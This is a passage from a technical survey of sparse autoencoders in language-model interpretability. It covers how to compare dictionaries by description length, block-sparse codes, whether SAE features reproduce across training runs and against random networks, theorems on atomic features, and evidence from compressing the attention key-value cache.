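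Individual atoms responded to short stretches of a curve. In the plane of the weekdays, different atoms covered the areas around different days. Most SAEs had some atoms that tracked the last digit of a year, firing on every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models place numbers on a circle with period 10, so the last digit of a year could well be a feature in its own right, and this split may be less of a failure than it looks.

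Atoms that share a curve can point in different directions, so clustering them by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail to group them. Bhalla and colleagues grouped atoms by whether they tend to fire together or separately, after accounting for how often each one fires and for its links to other atoms. They recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. However, they compared grouping methods on only nine atoms from three features, and they regard such grouping as a workaround.

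### Description length

One way to compare tiles with subspaces is to count the bits needed to send an activation vector, to a stated accuracy, to someone who already has the dictionary. For a sparse code, this description length consists mainly of the bits that identify the active atoms and give their coefficients. Information theorists call the number of bits the rate and the error the distortion, terms that *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) applies to SAEs.

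Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between SAEs by description length. Their method, MDL-SAEs (for minimal description length), has five steps:

1. Set the largest error allowed.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and different numbers of active atoms, and keep those within the limit.
3. Round the coefficients more and more coarsely until the error reaches the limit.
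4. Calculate the bits each atom needs from how often it takes each rounded value. A value with probability p costs −log2 p bits, so common values are cheap.
5. Select the SAE with the shortest description.

The bound k(B + log2 m) gives a quick estimate of the bits needed to describe an activation, where k is the number of active atoms, m is the number of atoms in the dictionary and B is the number of bits per coefficient. A published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 atoms, of which 65 are active on a typical token. With 7 bits per coefficient, the bound is 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for sending all 768 coordinates at 7 bits each.

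Most of this apparent saving comes from the SAE's error. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the 768 coordinates are nearly exact, a mismatch that Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. By Shannon's formula, ideal coding with a 7% error needs at most ½·log2(1/0.07), or 1.9 bits, per coordinate, which is about 1,470 bits in total. But the bound also overstates the SAE's description length, because it counts bits for the order in which the atoms are listed. Naming 65 atoms as an unordered set takes about 650 bits instead of 950, which reduces the SAE's total to about 1,100. The SAE's description may still be shorter, but by much less than a factor of four.

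### Why the sparsest code need not be the shortest

Fewer active atoms mean fewer coefficients to send, but usually require a larger dictionary, so each atom takes more bits to name. In the extreme case, every possible activation vector has its own atom and only one is ever active. For GPT-2 with texts of 128 tokens, the dictionary would need an atom for each possible text, and naming one would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but that figure multiplies the naming bits by the coefficient's 7 bits, while their own formula adds them.)

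SAEs trained directly on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, show this trade-off. All of them had the same mean squared error, about 0.015, and needed about 5 bits per nonzero coefficient. The widest dictionaries had the fewest active atoms, but those atoms looked like whole digits from the training set, and identifying which ones were active took many bits. The narrowest dictionaries had atoms that were small fragments, so each image needed many coefficients, which also took many bits. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Because these results come from images of digits, they are weak evidence about the activations of a language model.

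Maximizing sparsity and minimizing description length can also lead to different choices about whether to split a feature. Suppose that features A and B are independent and each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one atom for A and one for B, or three atoms for "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting makes the code sparser, lowering the average number of active atoms from 0.20 to 0.19, because only one atom is active when both features are present. But coding each atom separately takes 0.95 bits per input with three atoms, compared with 0.94 with two.

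Splitting does shorten the description if A and B nearly always occur together. If both are present on 9% of inputs, and each occurs alone on another 1%, splitting reduces the description length from 0.94 to 0.60 bits. A separate atom for a combination therefore reduces description length only when the combination is common enough, whereas it always improves sparsity.

A code can also save bits when one atom is active only if another is. All birds are animals, so the code can leave out whether "bird" is active when "animal" is not. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention groups of directions that are all active together as an especially interesting case.

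### Equal coefficients, unequal bits

Suppose four codes each describe a 768-dimensional vector with 64 coefficients of 8 bits. An ordinary sparse code chooses 64 of 3,072 atoms. Adaptive PCA chooses 64 of the 768 principal components, and fixed PCA uses the first 64. A block code arranges 3,072 directions into 768 blocks of four and chooses 16 whole blocks. Naming k items out of m takes log2 C(m, k) bits, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose them.

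| Code | Bits for names | Bits for coefficients | Total | Coefficients one could send with 957 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 of 3,072 atoms | 445 | 512 | 957 | 64 |
| 64 of 768 principal components | 314 | 512 | 826 | 75 |
| First 64 principal components | 0 | 512 | 512 | 119 |
| 16 of 768 four-dimensional blocks | 109 | 512 | 621 | 100 |

Almost half the bits in the ordinary sparse code identify which features are active, so comparing methods at 64 coefficients each gives the sparse code an unfair advantage. A fair comparison, using the same total number of bits, would give adaptive PCA 11 more components and fixed PCA 55 more.

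In GPT-2, the dictionary still seems to have a lower error than PCA, even if PCA is given extra components. Delisle and Tan's SAE of this size had an error of 0.141 outside the dominant direction. Each extra component would explain no more than the average of the 64 already in use, so adding them could at best reduce adaptive PCA's error from 0.362 to 0.25 and fixed PCA's from 0.545 to 0.15. These estimates ignore the small errors from rounding coefficients.

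The block code uses 336 fewer bits than the ordinary sparse code, but it must take its directions in fours. If only one of the four is useful, it wastes the other three coefficients. It will therefore often leave a larger error, which takes more bits to correct. If the error is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, reducing the squared error by a factor r takes 768·½·log2 r bits, so 336 bits are enough to reduce it by a factor of about 1.8. The block code then compresses better only if its squared error is less than about 1.8 times that of the ordinary code.

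### Codes made of blocks

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on a real network. Its block-sparse featurizers resemble TopK SAEs, but each unit is a block of b directions instead of one. For every block, the encoder calculates b coefficients, which may be negative, and the length of the vector they form. Two of the three variants keep the k longest blocks and set the rest to zero. The third shrinks every block toward zero and drops those that reach it. Because selection depends only on length, a block can stay active all the way around a circle while its coefficients track the position.

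On synthetic sums of lines, circles, spheres and other known shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the shape they matched, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

The real network was DINOv3 ViT-B, a vision model from Meta that produces a 768-dimensional activation vector for each image patch. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on its final layer, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 active blocks and 1 to 32 dimensions per block. A one-dimensional block (b = 1) is a single direction.

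A vector's description length is the number of bits needed to name the active blocks, specify the coefficients, and correct the remaining error, plus the vector's share of the bits needed to send the dictionary. The correction brings all the codes to the same error. If the remaining error along a direction has variance v and the permitted variance is δ, correcting it takes about ½·log2(v/δ) bits.

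They calculated this at errors of 1, 5, 10 and 20%. To decide which level mattered, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and gave them to linear probes trained for three tasks. Performance on classification and image segmentation barely dropped until the error reached about 20%, while depth estimation needed an error of 10% or less to keep 95% of its accuracy.

The Grassmannian variant, which keeps the directions within a block at right angles and uses the same vectors for encoding and decoding, gave the clearest results at an error of 20%. Its description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and every number of active blocks. The best block size fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, as expected if a large dictionary can tile curves well. Fel and colleagues report that the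 advantage of blocks holds for the other variants and error levels.

The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. For the variant that learns its encoder and decoder separately, as ordinary SAEs do, the best block size was between one and three, so in some settings single directions did at least as well as larger blocks. At b = 1, the Grassmannian variant is an SAE whose encoder can't differ from its decoder, so it may be an easy baseline to beat. Each comparison also fixed the number of active blocks while b grew, so larger blocks came with more coefficients. The most informative test would compare the shortest description that SAEs reach at any setting with the shortest that blocks reach. Fel and colleagues say that the minima are shallow, and that the direction of the effect is more reliable than any particular block size.

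Although each block had 16 dimensions available, the variance within a block was concentrated in about three on average.

That number can differ from the number of things that vary in the image. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, one 16-dimensional block responded to curved lines at every orientation. Orientation is a single angle, but as the line made one full turn, the block's output looped once in one plane, twice in a second plane and three times in a third. These planes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, so a feature with one degree of freedom used at least six dimensions. When Fel and colleagues replaced everything except the first loop with random noise, the second and third planes accounted for only 0.04% each, so the extra loops are not an artifact of the method.

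*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) independently tested the method on synthetic vectors with 128 features, half straight and half curved, with four active at a time. Blocks recovered 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for single SAE atoms. Grouping the atoms after training raised the SAE's score to 65%, or to 59% when some features tended to occur together, while the blocks still scored 77%.

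The blocks failed to match the features in two ways. Some curved features ended up in two blocks at nearly right angles to each other, even when there were as many blocks as features. A selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete reduced this problem, raising the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%. In other cases, one three-dimensional block represented up to three straight features. Using a mix of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks should have solved this, but features did not end up in blocks of the right size in any of the four training schemes that Jerpelea and Ananthram tried.

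### Whether a shorter block code reveals subspaces

A block code is shorter when the directions in a block tend to be active together, because one name can then identify several active directions. A feature with several dimensions would produce this pattern, but so would separate features that often occur together.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show how closely the second case can resemble the first. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of a large set of Wikipedia articles, and trained a small autoencoder to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and rebuild it. Each feature was one-dimensional by construction, since a word is either present or absent. Yet the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in their first two principal components.

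The circle came from how often the months occur together in the text. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and PCA on the raw word lists gives the same circle. Related words like these benefit from overlapping directions, as "Christmas" and "December" did earlier. A linear decoder could still read the presence of each month from the compressed vector, with an R² of 0.98. A block could describe much of the months' variation in few bits, although the underlying features are twelve separate words, several of which can be present at once.

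Elhage and colleagues had seen a simpler version of this in their toy networks. Features that occurred together tended to point at right angles to each other, forming small local sets of axes, and sometimes merged into a single feature. A block-sparse code would suit such a set well.

The comparison also depends on the formula log2 C(m, k), which treats every combination of atoms as equally likely. Suppose the 3,072 atoms in the earlier example came in 768 groups of four, and the atoms in each group always fired together. A sender who knew this could name 16 groups instead of 64 atoms, so the ordinary SAE would need 109 bits for names instead of 445, the same as the block code. A shorter block code therefore shows that atoms have dependencies the standard formula ignores, but not what causes them.

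Dependencies between neighboring activation vectors raise a similar issue. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* concerns independence between patches of an image. An ordinary SAE encodes each patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change its training loss. But an object usually covers several adjacent patches, and SAEs often assign different atoms to different parts of it.

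The remedy in that paper still uses single directions. It splits each patch's code into one part that should resemble the codes of neighboring patches and another for local detail. With TopK on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, this raised the score of the best single-atom detectors for labelled classes from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's score. Reconstruction got worse, mainly for fine detail.

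Fel and colleagues also found that four-dimensional blocks gave maps of active concepts about five times smoother than single directions did, and they took this as support for blocks. But if the maps from single directions also become smoother once the code accounts for neighboring patches, then their fragmentation isn't by itself a sign of features with several dimensions. Atoms shared between neighboring patches would also let an ordinary sparse code need fewer bits, since it could list only the atoms that change from one patch to the next. A description length calculated one vector at a time doesn't include this reduction.

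Prieto and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two kinds of circle apart. They call a feature presence-coding if it records whether something is there, and value-coding if it records a quantity such as a coordinate or an angle. A circle of presence-coding features should reflect which things occur together in the data, but a value-coding circle can appear without those correlations because the network uses the quantity in a computation.

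To demonstrate the second kind, they trained a network to predict the direction of one American city from another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network learned a map, with the cities' coordinates held in a subspace. Keeping only that subspace reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing it reduced accuracy to 22%, roughly chance.

Weekdays and months in language models are harder to classify, because they are correlated in text and also useful as quantities. Engels and colleagues changed models' answers to questions about dates by moving a vector around the circle, which suggests that those models do use the position as a value. Similarly, when Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations in Llama from the center of the "Wednesday" vectors to the center of the "Thursday" vectors, the output probabilities changed smoothly. These interventions are better evidence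 that a network uses a subspace than any count of bits is.

Such a subspace would contradict the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the multi-dimensional form of the linear representation hypothesis. We don't yet know whether blocks shorten the description of language model activations, because Fel and colleagues report description lengths for a vision model. They suspect that blocks would suit language poorly, and that describing its features may require units with a hierarchical or temporal structure instead.

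## Whether good compression finds the network's own features

A dictionary can rebuild activation vectors accurately from a few atoms without containing the directions the network uses. If a network has one true set of feature directions and good compression finds it, two dictionaries trained on the same data should have nearly the same atoms, but two SAEs often don't.

### Two runs on the same data

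*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. For each two SAEs compared, the Hungarian algorithm paired their atoms one-to-one to maximize average similarity. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoders' probe vectors. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

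Two SAEs with 32,768 atoms shared 42% of them on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Two with 131,072 atoms shared only 30% on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B. The matches are not due to chance, because in 4,096 dimensions the closest of 131,072 random directions to any given direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07.

Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched atoms slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's atoms had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run can therefore miss interpretable atoms that another run finds. The overlap between runs fell when dictionaries had more atoms or used more of them at once, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing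 up activation space, not a list of the features a model uses.

The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan identified explains why the most important atoms fail to recur, but not why so many others also fail to. The amount of training data matters more. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on far less data often reconstructed activations almost as well, but their dictionaries had not yet settled. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of atoms closely matched the large run's after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

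Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, as the amount of data grows, two runs converge on the same atoms, but only if training finds the best dictionaries and all of the best dictionaries contain the same atoms. The dispute is about whether real activations meet that last condition.

### Shared subspaces

An atom that fails to recur could be noise, or it could be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart using 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms, 64 of them active per token. For each atom, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a match, defined as an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. On average, an atom had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Around 52% of atoms were stable, with matches in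 at least 95% of the others, and 10% were unstable, with matches in at most 5%. These figures look better than those for Llama, probably because the model and dictionary are smaller and the test ignores the encoder.

Removing the stable atoms damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable atoms tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable atoms.

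Individual unstable atoms rarely recur, but the subspaces they span are very similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic 32-dimensional vectors built from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but an atom for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. As in the example of "cat" and "happy", the data don't determine which atoms to use within a plane. Curved features would cause the same problem, since many different sets of atoms can cover a circle.

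However, the shared subspace in GPT-2 is large, since the unstable atoms have an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 in a layer with 768 dimensions. Two sets of directions that each cover most of the space will overlap a good deal whatever they represent, so a recurring subspace is much weaker evidence than a recurring atom.

Recurrence doesn't guarantee correctness either. PCA gives essentially the same directions on every run over the same data, but it can't find more features than there are dimensions. At a similar number of active atoms, SAEs with an L1 penalty were far more stable than TopK SAEs, with 81% of atoms stable and 0.3% unstable, but they explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). The penalty may consistently favor one of several equally accurate codes, whether or not the network uses that one.

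With longer training, the share of unstable atoms fell at first and then leveled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled atoms from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so unstable atoms don't seem necessary for good compression.

### Interpretable atoms from untrained networks

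Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its atoms make sense to people. In the automated version, a language model reads texts that activate an atom, describes what they have in common, and uses the description to predict where else the atom is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models, and the reconstruction scores were also similar. The gap was wider for the smallest models. Accuracy fell to near chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

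In that control, the SAEs were probably finding directions for individual tokens. Each token in a random transformer still has a fixed starting vector, which the residual stream carries forward, so the activation vectors contain one direction for each token. An SAE that finds an atom for "percent" has found a direction that is really in the activations, though training did not put it there. Heap and colleagues found that atoms from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They leave open whether random networks merely preserve the sparse structure of text or also add to it.

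Stability separates the two cases better. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable atoms fell sharply. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, roughly three times the number of atoms in the dictionary, so each run may end up with a different selection or mixture of tokens.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the SAE instead of the network. They froze the atoms at random values, froze the encoder's probes at random values, or trained the atoms but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. On Gemma 2 2B, they report that these SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on the accuracy of descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts from a few atoms (0.69 against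 0.72), and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). Their explained variance was 0.79, against 0.85 for ordinary SAEs.

Atoms in the version with limited movement can still learn a good deal about a feature. An atom can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Most of that atom's length is still unrelated to the feature. If these scores barely change when atoms are this far from any feature's direction, high scores are poor evidence that an ordinary SAE has found the right directions.

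### Why the best code can merge concepts

The failures so far could be due to imperfect training. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* gives a reason to expect wrong atoms even from perfect training. In its simplest model, each concept is either present or absent, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The rate R is the average number of active atoms, not a number of bits, and the distortion D is the average squared error. If each atom stands for exactly one concept, then

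D + R = the average number of concepts present

This is because each concept present adds exactly 1 to the loss, whether or not the code includes its atom. If the code includes the atom, the number of active atoms rises by 1 and no error is left. If the code leaves it out, the squared error rises by the squared length of the concept's direction, which is also 1.

Merging concepts avoids this limit. Suppose concepts A and B are both present on 30% of inputs, A alone on 10%, B alone on 10%, and neither on 50%. The average number of concepts present per input is 0.8.

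| Dictionary | R | D | D + R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for A and B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Atoms for A and B, at most one active | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| One atom for A + B, active only when both are present | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Atoms for A, B and A + B, at most one active | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If only one atom may be active at a time, the single merged atom gives lower rate and distortion than separate atoms for A and B. Adding the merged atom to the separate ones removes the error. An SAE with one concept per atom can also reach zero error, but it needs 0.8 atoms per input instead of 0.5.

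Merging is worthwhile when the concepts occur together often enough, even if they are uncorrelated. If there is room for just one atom, the merged atom leaves less error than an atom for A whenever A occurs with B more often than without it. Two independent concepts that are each present on 60% of inputs meet this condition, because they occur together on 36% and A occurs without B on 24%. But most features are probably much rarer, and two rare features meet the condition only if they are strongly associated.

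The model also assumes that the encoder and decoder have no offsets and that each atom is an unweighted sum of concept directions. These simplifications are meant to isolate the effect of co-occurrence, not to describe real activations.

It then uses the trade-off to check existing measures of interpretability. Looser limits on rate and distortion should allow atoms to mix concepts less, so a measure that tracks mixing should show less of it. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, the automated description score indicated more mixing under looser limits in 89% of comparisons. This suggests that the score doesn't track mixing, but doesn't prove it, because the theorem concerns the least mixing possible within given limits, which ordinary SAE training doesn't try to achieve.

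### Too few active atoms

In practice an SAE can partially mix concepts by tilting one atom slightly toward another concept's direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that SAEs do this when researchers allow too few active atoms. The paper used synthetic vectors with 100 dimensions and 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active atoms learned all the features exactly. With five, it learned mixtures and had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit.

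They proved that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so an SAE that starts there will move away from it during training. Each atom picks up a small amount of every feature that tends to occur with its own, and a small negative amount of every feature that tends to be absent when its own is present. The atom for French poetry, for example, might contain a small amount of "not Harry Potter". The features were at right angles and there were fewer of them than dimensions, so crowding does not explain this.

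The result undermines the common practice of preferring the SAE with the lower error at a given number of active atoms, because someone following it would reject the correct dictionary. An SAE's lower error than PCA is still evidence that activations have sparse structure, but not that the SAE's atoms point in the right directions.

Too many active atoms also cause mixing, though many atoms remain correct. To find a suitable number, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms, which should be low when atoms don't share ingredients. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true number. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active atoms, and classifiers that used only a few atoms worked best near the same point. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100 active atoms. The average can stay nearly flat over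 a wide range, so it is better for ruling out numbers that are too low than for finding the best one.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that reducing the number of active atoms from 80 to 32 raised the share of stable atoms from 50% to 62%. If 32 is too few for GPT-2, the dictionary with 32 active atoms may be less accurate even though it is more reproducible. Separate runs can make the same mistakes because correlations in the data determine how atoms mix.

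### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that a network could have one true set of features despite this instability. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K directions out of M, with positive coefficients. The directions must also be distinct enough that no two lists of K or fewer coefficients give the same vector, even approximately. They call the features in this sum atomic.

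Their uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any other that rebuilds every vector exactly and meets the same condition on its directions:

- No such dictionary can manage with fewer than K active atoms on every input.
- One with M atoms, at most K of them active, must be the same dictionary in a different order.
- One with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K of them on some inputs.

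The paper calls the largest number of active atoms the "description length", so in this theorem the term doesn't refer to bits.

An example from the paper shows where the doubling comes from. Suppose you often see a tree beside a sidewalk and invent the word "sidewalktree" to replace "tree" and "sidewalk". To describe a tree alone, you now need "sidewalktree" and a second word that means "no sidewalk". You use two words instead of one, and your vocabulary is no smaller than before.

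The theorem doesn't apply to the table above, where adding a merged atom reduced the maximum number of active atoms from two to one without any error. Peng and colleagues require the data to be rich, meaning that every set of K features occurs together, with values varied enough that they don't all fall into a finite number of smaller subspaces. In the table, A and B had the value 1 whenever they occurred, so one atom for A + B covered every case in which both occurred. If B can be 2, 3 or 0.4 while A is 1, no finite number of merged atoms covers every case, so separate atoms for A and B are necessary.

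Many features plausibly take graded values, but the condition on combinations of features is hard to meet because some combinations are impossible, such as any that includes "bird" but not "animal". The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, which no SAE achieves.

A second theorem, the recovery principle, is closer to practice. It concerns dictionaries with m atoms, fewer than M, that rebuild the data only approximately. Let pi be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common ones. Then the dictionary contains a close match for every feature with

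pi ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and the dictionary recovers more and more features, starting with the most common. Runs can therefore differ in their rarer atoms even if all the features are real.

The conditions are that exactly K features are active on each input, the dictionary uses at most K atoms per input, and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The features' values must also be well spread out. No feature can be active almost every time another is, which excludes the strongest reason for merging the two. A third theorem relaxes this last condition for families in which a "parent" feature such as "pet" is active whenever a "child" such as "dog" is.

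The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features certain to be recovered grows only as the square root of the number of atoms. For 131,072 atoms, that is about 360, up to a constant factor. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations.

Korznikov and colleagues got mixed results in their own simulation, which had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones, as the principle predicts. But three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of all features while explaining 71% of the variance, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none.

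These failures don't refute the theorem, which applies only to dictionaries with nearly optimal error. An SAE that leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained is far from optimal when the true directions could leave much less. The setting was also unusually crowded. By the formula given earlier, basis pursuit would need about 200 dimensions to read such vectors reliably, even if it were given every direction. But the simulation does show that ordinary training can produce dictionaries with much higher error than the theorem allows.

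### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which other programs use to compare texts. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on the vectors of 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many atoms in a small dictionary persist in every larger one. In the dictionaries of 4,096 atoms, 73% of Gemini's atoms and 69% of Nemotron's had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. Matching atoms by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 60% and 66%. More common features were more likely to persist.

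The second is that dictionaries trained on different data should share the features common to both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across pairs of datasets, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it. For principal components, the share was mostly 0% and never above 15%. PCA is an easy baseline to beat because its directions can rotate freely when several have similar variance. SAEs trained on an embedding model with random weights would be a harder baseline, given what Heap and colleagues found.

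Earlier researchers had seen broad features split into narrower ones as dictionaries grew, but the theory's third, more surprising prediction is that the broad features eventually return. For example, if an SAE has one atom for the features "pet", "dog" and "cat", it learns mostly "pet". With two atoms, it learns "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", so no atom is active for all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately.

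Peng and colleagues looked for this pattern in word prefixes, places and biological species. At every level of all three hierarchies, the best single atom detected the category most accurately in the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. The Gemini atom for the prefix "a" shows the full cycle. In the 512-atom dictionary, it was active on 96% of inputs with the prefix "ab". With 2,048 atoms, this fell to 24%, because a separate atom was active on most of those inputs instead. With 131,072, it rose back to 95%.

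Size may not be the cause, however. The two largest dictionaries were also the only ones with 128 active atoms per text, while the smallest had 32. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active atoms as the largest, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active atoms, in agreement with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. This supports the idea that suitable sparsity reveals the right features, but weakens the case that parents return because dictionaries grow.

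All three results are consistent with the theory, but they test it only loosely. Nobody knows C or how common each feature is, so the theory doesn't predict what share of atoms should match, and a persistence rate of 30% would fit it just as 70% does. Paulo and Belrose's finding that the overlap between runs falls as dictionaries grow also fits, because the number of recovered features can rise while their share of the dictionary shrinks.

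### From embeddings to intermediate layers

Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the residual stream. An embedding is a model's final output, so it only has to summarize a text. An intermediate layer of a generative model also has to hold whatever later layers need, which can include numbers represented as points on a helix and the enormous values of massive activations. Exact sums of at most K atomic features may describe these vectors less well than they describe embeddings.

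In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, half the atoms at one intermediate layer recurred in almost every run, which is somewhat encouraging. Those runs used a single dataset and dictionary size, so they don't show whether the same atoms would persist in larger dictionaries or on different text. A fair test would vary the dictionary's size while keeping the number of active atoms fixed, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights.

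Even atoms that passed this test might describe regularities in text that the network records but never uses. Ruling that out would require intervening on a generative model, because an embedding has no later layers to affect.

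## Evidence from compressing the attention cache

Interpretability researchers train dictionaries to understand networks, but engineers also train them to save memory while a language model runs. The engineers' use is a more practical test of sparse structure because the model generates its answers from the reconstructed vectors.

### Keys and values

An attention module has several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each with 128 coordinates in many models. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, divides each result by √128, and uses softmax to convert them into positive weights that add up to 1. Its output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its token's weight.

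The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so models store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (Staniszewski and Łańcucki, 2025) gives the cache's size as 4·L·H·c·t bytes, for L layers, H heads with their own keys and values, c coordinates per vector and t tokens. The 4 is there because each head stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, at two bytes per coordinate. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 such heads and 128 coordinates per vector, so each token takes 131,072 bytes. A text of 128,000 tokens takes about 17 gigabytes, roughly as much as the model's weights.

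The linear representation hypothesis predicts that these vectors are also sparse sums of fixed directions. If the residual stream is a sum z1a1 + z2a2 + …, then multiplying it by the key matrix W gives z1·Wa1 + z2·Wa2 + …, which has the same feature values and a new set of fixed directions. (Models rescale the stream first, but this mainly multiplies all the feature values by a common factor.) But keys could be sparse sums even if much of the stream is not, because a key has only 128 coordinates and the stream in this model has 4,096.

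Engineers shrink the cache with three of the methods introduced earlier, and success would mean something different for each:

- **Low-rank methods:** if they lose nothing, the vectors occupy only part of their space. Features could lie along directions in that part, but so could any other code.
- **Rounding:** if it works, small errors do little harm, which is almost no evidence about directions.
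- **Sparse codes:** if they work, and work less well on vectors without sparse structure, that supports the usual form of the hypothesis.

Another approach, eviction, deletes whole tokens from the cache, so it tests which tokens matter and not how their vectors are built.

### One subspace for every token

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KV-CoRE*, measured how close keys and values come to being low-rank. For each layer, they joined the vectors of all the heads and computed an effective rank, which is the number of equally strong directions that would have the same spread as the actual ones. In Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was about 42% of the maximum for keys and 72% for values. Keys are therefore easier to compress by low-rank approximation, but neither keys nor values lie in a small subspace.

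A low-rank method can still do well if it discards the right directions. Keys affect the output only through their dot products with queries, so variation in the keys along a direction where queries have no component doesn't matter. *BELT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) chose key directions to preserve the attention weights rather than the keys themselves, and learned how many directions each head needs. Removing 70% of the cache lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy on six commonsense tests only from 71.29% to 70.45%. Rounding the remaining numbers to 3 bits brought the total compression to a factor of 17.8, with an accuracy of 69.36%.

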